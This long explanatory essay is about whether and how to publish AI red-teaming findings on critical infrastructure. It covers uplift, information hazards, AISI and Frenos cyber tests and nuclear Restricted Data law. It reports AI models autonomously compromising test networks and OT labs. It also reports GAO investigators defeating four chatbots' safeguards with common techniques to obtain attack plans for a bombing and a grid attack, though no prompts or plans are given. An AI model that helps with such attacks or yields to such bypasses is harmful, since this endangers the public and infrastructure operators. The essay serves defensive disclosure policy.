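# Publishing safety research on critical infrastructure without helping attackers

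## What infrastructure safety research produces, and why publishing it is difficult

Researchers at AI companies, government institutes and security firms test whether AI systems could help someone attack a power grid, a waterworks, a nuclear site or a chemical plant. When a test shows that an AI system could, the team has evidence that operators, AI developers and governments need, but also a record of how the attack worked. It must then decide what to publish, what to share privately with the people who can fix the weakness, and what to withhold. If the team publishes nothing, operators get no warning and other researchers can't check the claim, but if it publishes everything, the record is permanently available to anyone who wants it.

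Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power grids, nuclear sites, waterworks and chemical plants. The computers and controllers that run their physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office networks staff use for email and accounting. Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The practice is older than AI. For example, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office have covertly tested the controls on radioactive material in person. In AI red-teaming, testers usually give a model a task that an attacker might give it and measure how much of it the model can complete.

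A finding, tool or skill is dual use when it serves both protection and attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, applies the term to AI's skill with software, because capabilities that speed up the discovery and patching of flaws could also make those flaws easier to exploit. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Careful work therefore carries more of this risk than careless work, since an attack plan that experts have checked could help more people than one full of errors.

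### The parts of a study

Researchers usually choose which parts of a study to publish. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, gives the scores but omits the technical details because deployed systems may still be vulnerable. Irregular reported the flaws to those affected. Most studies in this field similarly divide into seven parts whose value to defenders and to attackers differs a good deal.

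| Part | What it contains | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | The kind of weakness, and whether the test succeeded | High: grounds for attention and spending | Low: only the knowledge that an attack is possible |
| Scores | Success rates, times and costs for each model | High for developers and governments that track change | Low to moderate: a guide to the most capable model |
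| Method | The test environment, the grading rules and the software that steers the model | High for researchers who want to check the result | Moderate to high: the steering software may work as an attack tool |
| Prompts | The exact inputs to the model | High for the model's developer, low for a plant operator | High until the developer blocks them |
| Model outputs | The plans, code or advice that the model produced | High for experts who judge whether the output would work | High where the output is correct |
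| Facility data | Layouts, settings and network records of a real site | High for that site's operator, low for everyone else | High, and for a long time |
| The fix | A patch, a changed setting or a protective barrier | Highest of all | Moderate: a pointer to the flaw at sites that have not yet acted |

These ratings are rough, and some change over time. A prompt loses most of its value to attackers once the developer has trained the model to refuse it, if the developer still controls the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, however, and copies already downloaded never get the fix, so the prompt stays useful for as long as people use those copies.

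Of the outputs in the table, scores arguably offer defenders the most benefit for the least help to attackers. Irregular measured an average success rate of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on single exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, the two models scored about the same, at 52% and 51%. These results are useful to defenders because they suggest that monitoring is about as effective against the newer model as against the older one. They give an attacker almost nothing that would help in a particular break-in.

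Whether to publish the method is harder to decide. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026), Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, told a US House subcommittee about attackers who get dangerous results from less capable models by adding a purpose-built harness, which is software built around a model to put it to work. A research team that released its harness so that others could replicate the study might therefore give criminals a component they now have to build themselves. Publishing the fix carries a similar risk, because Joyce also reported that attackers use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before the owners of the affected systems can install patches.

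Facility data is the easiest part to leave out of a publication. A conclusion about a model seldom depends on which plant supplied the network records for the test, so the team can omit the records with little loss to the science. For many sites, releasing them is also illegal.

### Why operational technology is slow to fix

When a company learns of a flaw in ordinary software, it can often send out a fix within weeks, and most of the harm in publishing the details ends once customers install it. Fixing flaws is harder for operators of industrial plants. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that many of them lack staff and money. Testing or upgrading the equipment can also interrupt a service that has to keep running. A disclosure deadline that gives a software company plenty of time may pass before a water utility's next planned shutdown.

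The age of the equipment makes this worse. Manufacturers built OT to run for decades and withstand physical stress, assuming it would stay disconnected from other networks, but operators have since connected much of it. SimSpace's *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, a vendor's account and so not neutral, describes controllers older than some of the employees around them, and control screens running on operating systems whose maker ended support years ago. Some of this equipment will never receive a patch. In a November 2026 report, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked for special protection of "unpatchable" systems, according to a summary in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Operators can only put a barrier around such systems. The flaw itself remains, so attack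 details published this year could still be accurate when the plant closes.

OT failures can also damage machinery, which cannot be restored from a backup like a crashed office server. The same coalition cited a survey in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd. Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to utilities, says in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that utilities take months to recover. Sabin noted that industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. This qualifies the point about true information, because a flawed attack plan that would be nearly worthless against a bank might still do damage at a water works.

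A research team also cannot easily tell whether an earlier publication did harm. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring, according to figures from the OT security company Dragos in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 2025, 30% of Dragos's incident investigations began with only a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. The absence of known misuse is therefore weak evidence that a past paper was safe.

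Few people understood these systems, and that protected them for years. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reported from interviews with security specialists that the expertise and effort OT demanded often discouraged hackers. The specialists said AI is removing this obstacle for attackers while giving defenders capabilities they never had before. This matters for publication because protection that depends on scarce knowledge weakens whenever that knowledge spreads, whether through a paper or an AI model.

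### What AI systems can now do

The longest public series of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range. It failed on the industrial one, but AISI observed that it got stuck in the office-network sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with OT. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts the following month.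 Neither network had defenders, and the model started with access to both.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network rather than a power plant, despite its name. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a planted weak path for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

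Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. These costs would deter almost nobody. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

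Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. AISI still thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two evaluations used different targets, and Zero Energy's lack of active defenders may account for much of the disagreement.

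Zero Energy matters to infrastructure indirectly. It contains no industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview had stalled on office networks in April, and models can now get through a much better protected one. Models have also succeeded in tests on OT itself. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective across eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory, and moved physical equipment. The laboratory belongs to Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells security services. *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (Process Online, 2026) describes a first case from outside the laboratory, in which an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to identify and target an OT environment. Dragos examined the case, which was part of an intrusion into several government organisations between December 2025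 and February 2026.

The security company Frenos ran the broadest comparison of AI models on industrial systems, which Sabin reported in October 2026. Frenos gave 10 models information about potential targets and asked them to assemble the steps towards a set objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts about evenly, each model made about 250, which is too few to distinguish 36.2% from 31.9% with confidence but enough to distinguish either from 90%.

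These numbers may overstate or understate what the models can do. The task was planning, and a plan that passes a grader may fail on real equipment. Frenos also has a commercial interest, since it sells simulated penetration testing of OT, according to its business partner Claroty (2026). But the researchers used a fairly simple harness, and Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have given the models a greater advantage.

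Frenos did not name the models, which denies attackers a ranking but also limits what others can learn from the results. A low score can mean that a model lacked the ability or that its safeguards made it refuse, and outsiders can't test which without knowing the model. A utility also can't find out whether the model its staff use is one of the three that succeeded nine times in ten. AISI named every model in its Zero Energy results. A September 2026 report on tests against industrial controllers, covered by Jones (2026) in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, also named its model, Anthropic's Claude. Naming a model is easier to defend when its developer can still add safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic can. Naming an open-weight model would help attackers choose one, and the developer could do little about copies people had downloaded.

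## Operational uplift: what it is and how to judge it before publishing

AISI, which named the models it tested, and Frenos, which did not, both had to judge how much a published detail would help an attacker. This help is usually called operational uplift. It is how much a source, which can be an AI model, a paper or a person, adds to someone's ability to carry out a real attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift more narrowly, for AI models and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It counts only what a non-expert gains from the model beyond what public tools, such as a search engine, offer.

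Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a chatbot or a paper and what they could do without it. Tests often show only the first. When a chatbot writes out an attack plan, the tester doesn't learn what the same person could have put together without it, so Gupta and colleagues do not accept harmful output alone as evidence of uplift. The estimate also depends on who the person is. A paper that would save a novice months of reading may not help a control engineer, who may be missing only one detail that the novice couldn't use.

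A research team has to judge the model's uplift separately from the uplift its own paper would give, because the two can differ widely. A paper that states in one sentence that a model gave strong help to would-be attackers may itself give them almost none, while one that finds a model useless could help them a good deal if it prints the failed plan with the experts' corrections.

Novelty, secrecy and alarming language are poor substitutes for this comparison. A newly discovered flaw gives no uplift if no machine still in use has it, a classified document may contain nothing an attacker could use, and alarming text may be wrong. But a dull, accurate maintenance manual that has been online for years can give real uplift to someone who did not know which manual to read.

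### What raises uplift

Specific detail raises uplift because it saves an attacker work. An attacker who reads only that some industrial controllers have weak access controls must still find a site, learn what equipment it uses and work out what to do there. Records from a particular plant remove much of that work, although they help only at that plant and lose value if the operator changes the settings.

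Assembling public facts saves an attacker a different kind of work. Anyone can read facts scattered over hundreds of documents, but an attacker would still have to find them, notice that they belong together and put them in order. That takes judgment as well as time, and many people who could follow a finished plan could not have written it.

Reliability is easier to overlook. Gupta and colleagues include it among their criteria, asking whether a model's instructions would work across users with a given frequency, not just once for an expert. It matters for publication because an attacker with ten plausible answers, one of them correct, still has to find out which one. The attacker could learn this from a study that publishes its experts' marks for each answer, even if all ten answers were already online.

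Finally, uplift depends on how many people have everything they need for an attack except the published information. Attacking a plant may also require money, access and a willingness to risk prison. A published detail doesn't help someone who lacks these, so thousands of people could read it and only a handful, or nobody, might be able to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a related, continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experienced attackers more efficient or let novices do what they could not do before. If the main effect is on novices, the number of people who lack only knowledge is probably much larger, and so is the harm a careless publication could do.

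### "It was already public": the GAO tests

Researchers often argue that publishing an attack detail adds nothing if it is already public. The best recent test of that argument is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. With experts' help, its investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned each of the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to one scenario. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending the account. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques, and all four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

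The public summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* states that the information was not new. What the chatbots added was assembly, turning it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Even on the shortest reading, two working weeks are about 80 hours, nearly seven times as long as 12. If that is roughly right, the argument from public availability fails for assembled plans, since every fact in a plan can be public while the plan still saves an attacker most of the work. (The US government made a similar argument in 1979, when it went to court over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb written from public sources.)

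It is unclear how far the comparison can be trusted. In describing its method, GAO mentions no investigators who attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the "weeks or months" looks like an informed estimate rather than a measurement. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported further limits. Each chatbot faced only one scenario, and Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not a statistically significant sample. GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" in it, but did not test every step.

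Some details were also wrong. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators consulted experts and visited sites, and found misplaced roads in one case and a physical obstacle to the attack in another. An attacker could discover such mistakes by checking the plan at the site, so the mistakes reduce the uplift but don't remove it.

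Four successes out of four show that this can happen, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it does. Even if the four chatbots were interchangeable, a true success rate of just under one half would produce four out of four about one time in 20.

The companies mostly replied that their products had changed. Google told GAO that the tests used earlier models, and OpenAI told ABC News the same about ChatGPT, according to Lichtenberg. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reported. The replies about older models do not weaken the finding, which concerned the models people were using in the spring. They do matter to the decision to publish, because a report on models no longer in use helps an attacker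 less than a report on current ones.

#### What GAO withheld

Like any research team, GAO had to decide what to publish, and it withheld a good deal. It called the chatbots Platforms A to D and did not reveal which was which. Its exhibits include a redacted timeline, a modified image and a simulated map in place of the original. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the agency redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse, and shared its findings with the companies on request. The release came on 18 November, about seven months after the tests in April, although the audit took up most of that time.

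Identifying the platforms by letter instead of name withheld little useful information from the public. Each chatbot was run only once, and the scenarios differed, so the results could not support a fair ranking, but an attacker might have used named results to choose where to start. Users could not tell which company's safeguards had failed in which way, but all four had failed, so the practical advice would have been the same with names.

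GAO was less careful with the plans themselves. Its results table gives the method and type of target for each platform, and news coverage repeated those details and others. GAO did not need them to conclude that common techniques defeat the safeguards of all four chatbots. The political response did not depend on them either. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, cited the general finding when she announced hearings on AI risks the day the report came out.

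So the claim that public information adds nothing holds for some parts of a study and fails for others. It is close to true of GAO's headline. Lichtenberg notes that the report itself cites a June statement in which Anthropic acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed. The claim is false of a complete plan, and it is less true of isolated facts than it used to be. When piecing facts together took months, a team could fairly assume that nobody would make use of a stray detail in an appendix, but an AI model can now combine that detail with other information online in an afternoon.

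### Three models of the publication decision

Three older works offer ways to think about the choice. None of them was written about AI tests on infrastructure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies hazards partly by the form in which information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known. Complete plans like those in GAO's tests are data hazards. GAO's headline is at most an attention hazard, since people with bad intentions can learn from it where to look.

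Attention hazards have at least one documented example. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. Alan Cullison published the message in 2004 in his Atlantic article *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive*. It is one message from one group, and it concerns motive more than ability, but it suggests that repeating public facts can do harm. A team can use Bostrom's typology to notice such risks, but not to weigh them against the benefits of a warning.

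*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the law professor Peter Swire, weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Swire wanted to explain why many computer scientists held that secrecy gives no security, while the military held that "loose lips sink ships." He argued that any disclosure helps both attackers and defenders to some degree, and that the two communities disagreed because they worked under different conditions. In his model, openness is best when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, which he thought was often true of open-source software. Secrecy is best in the opposite case. When disclosure would help both a lot, he suggested sharing the information among trusted parties.

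Swire also explained that a hidden defence works best against the first attack, and becomes less useful the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt and the more easily they tell one another. Secrecy therefore does little to protect a public chatbot, because anyone can try again within seconds and post the result. It works better for the layout of a control room, since an intruder may get only one attempt and be arrested during it. An AI red-teaming study on infrastructure usually includes both kinds of information, which is a reason to decide separately whether to publish each.

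Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the question for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). In software, disclosing a flaw often favours defence, and they warned against assuming that the custom of disclosure suits other fields too. They asked whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can absorb and apply it. For defenders, they asked how much effort would go into finding a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Fixes spread easily in software but slowly in OT.

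Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that disclosure can be irreversible, whereas a team that withholds a finding can still release it later. They argue that this asymmetry should count when the consequences are very uncertain. It is a good reason to start with less detail, but it can be overstated. Withholding a finding can also have irreversible consequences if an attack happens in the meantime because an operator had no warning.

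When several teams have the same finding and each can publish alone, the least cautious team tends to decide whether the details come out. Wasil and colleagues apply this idea, known as the "unilateralist's curse", to companies that build AI, but the arithmetic is the same for papers. If five teams have found the same weakness and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the details safe to print, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will print the details.

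### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year on a certain kind of plant and 1% succeed, for an average of 0.1 successes a year. A research team then publishes a paper that gives enough detail to raise the success rate to 1.5%, or 0.15 successes a year, but also prompts operators to make fixes. To return the average to 0.1, the fixes must prevent 0.05 of those 0.15 successes, or one third. The paper does more good than harm only if they prevent more than that.

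Only the ratio between the two success rates matters. If a more abstract version of the paper raised the rate from 1% to 1.1%, the fixes would have to prevent just over 9% of successes to offset the increase. If a more detailed version raised it to 3%, they would have to prevent two thirds. A team that can prompt the same fixes with less detail should therefore do so, even if it is confident that the fixes will work.

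The example assumes that the fixes take effect at once, which rarely happens in OT. Suppose the equipment will be in use for another 10 years, and publication adds 0.5 expected successes over that time. If the fixes arrive after five years, they can reduce only the 0.75 successes expected in the remaining five. To offset the increase from publication, they have to prevent 0.5 of those, or two thirds.

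| Years until the fixes take effect | Share of later successes the fixes must prevent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 7 | More than 100%, so no fix is good enough |

For equipment with T years left and a delay of d years, the required share is T / (3 × (T − d)). It passes 100% once the delay exceeds two thirds of the equipment's remaining life. For equipment that will never receive a fix, the paper in this example can only do harm.

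The requirement is stricter if the paper also attracts attackers. If attempts rose from 10 to 12 a year, there would be 0.18 successes a year, and immediate fixes would have to prevent 44% of them. The team should also compare publication with a private warning to operators, not only with silence. If a private warning alone would prevent 20% of successes, it would leave 0.08 a year. To match that, the fixes that follow publication would have to prevent 47% of successes, even if attempts stayed at 10 a year. Publication is much easier to justify when private warnings have failed, or when nobody knows which operators to warn.

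The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. If a team expects fixes to stop minor incidents but not disasters, it would have to weight each successful attack by the damage caused.

In practice nobody knows the inputs this precisely, and the team cannot learn them quickly from experience. At 10 attempts a year, the chance of seeing no successful attack in a decade is 37% if the success rate is 1%, and 22% if it is 1.5%. The team could therefore conclude very little from a decade without a successful attack about whether its paper had raised the risk. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption the decision depends on. If publication looks worthwhile with a one-year delay but harmful with a five-year delay, the team's next step is to ask operators how long the fix would take.

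### Why uplift is hard to measure

Uplift studies are the natural way to replace such guesses with evidence. In these experiments, researchers give some people access to a source, deny it to others and compare how well they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as priorities for biological and chemical security.

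Bengio and colleagues describe studies of how AI affects actual weapons development as rare, expensive and constrained by law and ethics. The most convincing study would let participants build the weapon, but treaties and criminal law forbid that whatever the experiment's purpose. Researchers therefore have participants write plans, which experts grade, or give them harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills. The data that could show how well these substitutes predict real success is often classified. Evaluators also report their results in varying detail or withhold them, so outsiders cannot easily combine studies. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

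Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, ran one of the larger planning studies. They divided non-experts into three groups. One planned an attack with only public tools, another planned with an AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from.

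The model sometimes gave instructions that experts rated as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift in only the radiological domain, one of the four weapons domains. This is the clearest evidence that impressive output is not the same as uplift. A team that judged only the quality of the instructions would have reported a danger in domains where the comparison did not confirm one.

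The design measures how much a model improves an existing plan by comparing the third group's second day with its first. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The comparison between people who planned with and without the model from the start does not have this problem.

Small studies can also miss effects large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference, but with so few teams it could easily have missed an important one, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that more recent controlled studies and benchmarks suggest AI can help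 substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though they want larger studies to confirm this.

Unlike weapons researchers, infrastructure researchers can legally test an attack on a simulated network or in an isolated laboratory, with the owner's permission, instead of asking experts to guess whether it would work. Most of the tests done so far, including those by AISI and Booz Allen, measured what a model can do, not how much it helps people. To measure uplift, a laboratory would have to give the same task to two similar groups of people, one with the model and one without. It could measure a paper's uplift the same way, using a draft.

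## Restricted Data: nuclear information that is secret from the start

Research teams usually judge uplift for themselves, but the US Congress made much of that judgement in advance for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making a nuclear weapon can be secret from the moment somebody writes it down, even if the writer works alone and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this information "born secret" or "born classified". Two Princeton researchers now argue that the Act also covers what AI models write. If they are right, a red-teamer testing a chatbot may end up holding a nuclear secret.

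### What the Act covers

The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain forms of uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

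The government has released most civilian reactor information since 1954, although the third subject, read literally, would cover every nuclear power station. The department's current rules appear in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations (eCFR). They presume that information on civilian power reactors is unclassified, except for uranium enrichment technology, and that detailed weapon designs are classified. A study of whether AI could help someone build a bomb could therefore easily fall under Restricted Data, but a study of whether it could help someone disrupt a reactor's control computers normally would not. Other laws still protect many details of the plant.

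Information stops being Restricted Data when the department decides that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* requires the department to review Restricted Data continuously to find information that can be released. Some information moves instead to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of weapons and, despite its name, is still classified. The department can also move information from that category back to Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* describes how Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for that power in 2011. Congress granted it in 2013.

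Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the information, though officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is credible enough. A tester who finds a model's answer already posted on a website therefore can't assume they are free to repeat it.

#### How it differs from ordinary classification

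Most US government secrets are secret because an official classified them under a presidential order. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a history of US classification, Restricted Data is unique in two ways. Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from its origin, without an official's decision. It also doesn't have to belong to the government or come from government work.

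The department's rules don't fit this doctrine neatly. To classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, eCFR requires a written decision by the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary, who can't delegate it, followed by a public notice that need not reveal any details. But under eCFR's *Introduction*, new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's Director of Classification has ruled on it. A private tester could therefore be unsure whether a transcript is already Restricted Data or becomes so only after the secretary or deputy secretary signs a decision.

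The department rewrote these rules in its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) but said it had changed only the wording of the section on private information. The tension therefore remains, and few cases have tested it. According to Quist, the first written decision of this kind came in June 2001 and concerned a private method of enriching uranium. A court would probably give the statute more weight than the regulation, and the statute requires no such decision. Even so, a prosecutor would struggle to explain why a private citizen should have recognised information as secret before the secretary had declared it so.

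### The offences and the injunction

The main offence involving Restricted Data, set out in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, is to communicate, transmit or disclose it to anyone, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Someone who does so intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone without that intent, but with "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Acquiring the data is a separate offence that requires intent.

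| Act | Who can commit the offence | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the US or to help a foreign nation, or reason to believe that the data will be used to do so |
| Acquiring it | Anyone | Intent only |
| Disclosing it to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal employees, contractors and licensees, and their staff | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data |

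The offence in the bottom row comes from the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*. A person can commit it without intending or expecting harm to the country. It covers contractors of any US agency, not only those who do nuclear work, so the staff of an AI company with an unrelated federal contract appear to fall within its wording. Good intentions protect a tester at such a company less than they protect an independent researcher.

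When the government judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an order to stop them. The government has used this power against a publisher once.

### United States v. The Progressive

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He and his editors believed that government secrecy gave the public a false sense of security, and they wanted to show that a reporter without a clearance could find out the secret. An editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Two days later the department's general counsel called to say that the article contained Restricted Data and asked the magazine not to publish it. The next day an official met the editors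 and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard by Judge Robert Warren, the magazine argued that its article contained only what any diligent person could find. The government conceded that some of the material was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". GAO's finding about chatbots is similar, since the harm comes from putting pieces of information together.

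Warren accepted much of the government's case. He thought the article could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it false starts, though he doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts mattered and asking the right questions. He decided the case on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

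The judge proposed that a panel of five mediators try to settle the dispute first. When the parties did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial. He said he knew of no earlier order of this kind against a US publication.

Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were "not found in the public realm", alongside information from scattered public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had given evidence for the government that supported this. Because the ruling concerned a mixture of public and non-public material, Warren did not have to decide what would happen if every concept in an article had already been in print. Later writers often describe the case as a ruling that public facts can become secret when combined, which goes slightly further than Warren went.

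No higher court decided it either. Quist recounts that the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere while an appeal was pending. On 1 October 1979, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word ruling, "Dismissed" (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine printed the article in November. Court orders had held it back for less than seven months, and they became pointless once another publisher had gone ahead, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

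The ruling's authority is therefore modest. Later judges can cite it, and Parker (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, holds that it still provides precedent, but none of them has to follow it. They also have little else to cite, because publishers had usually done as the government asked. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, asked Scientific American to cut parts of Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed.

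#### The student who designed a bomb

Three years before the Progressive case, Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips tried to prove a similar point by designing an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. He described himself as a below-average physics student and concluded that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." Nobody built the device, so the claim that the design was workable rests on opinion.

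Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute. That may be true, but there is some reason for caution because Quist lists several disputes over privately produced nuclear information, including those involving Scientific American and The Progressive, and does not mention Phillips among them. The story is better evidence for Phillips's argument, that the shortage of material protects the world more than the shortage of knowledge, than for any rule about student papers.

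### Can a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson point out that Restricted Data can come from anyone, including someone who combines public sources. They infer that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that liability is likely even if the model drew only on public text. If the model runs on its developer's servers, they think the outputs alone might be secret, since the developer can filter them. If the model is open-weight, anyone can run it without the filter, so they suggest that the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training encoded the information in them. They hedge much of this argument, which depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

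#### Whether the developer communicates anything

Only a person can commit the offence. The eCFR's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and governments, but not software, so the obvious defendant is the company that runs the model. In one sense the company clearly transmits the answer, because its servers send the text to the user. The medium does not matter, since Warren held that printing something in a magazine counts as communicating it.

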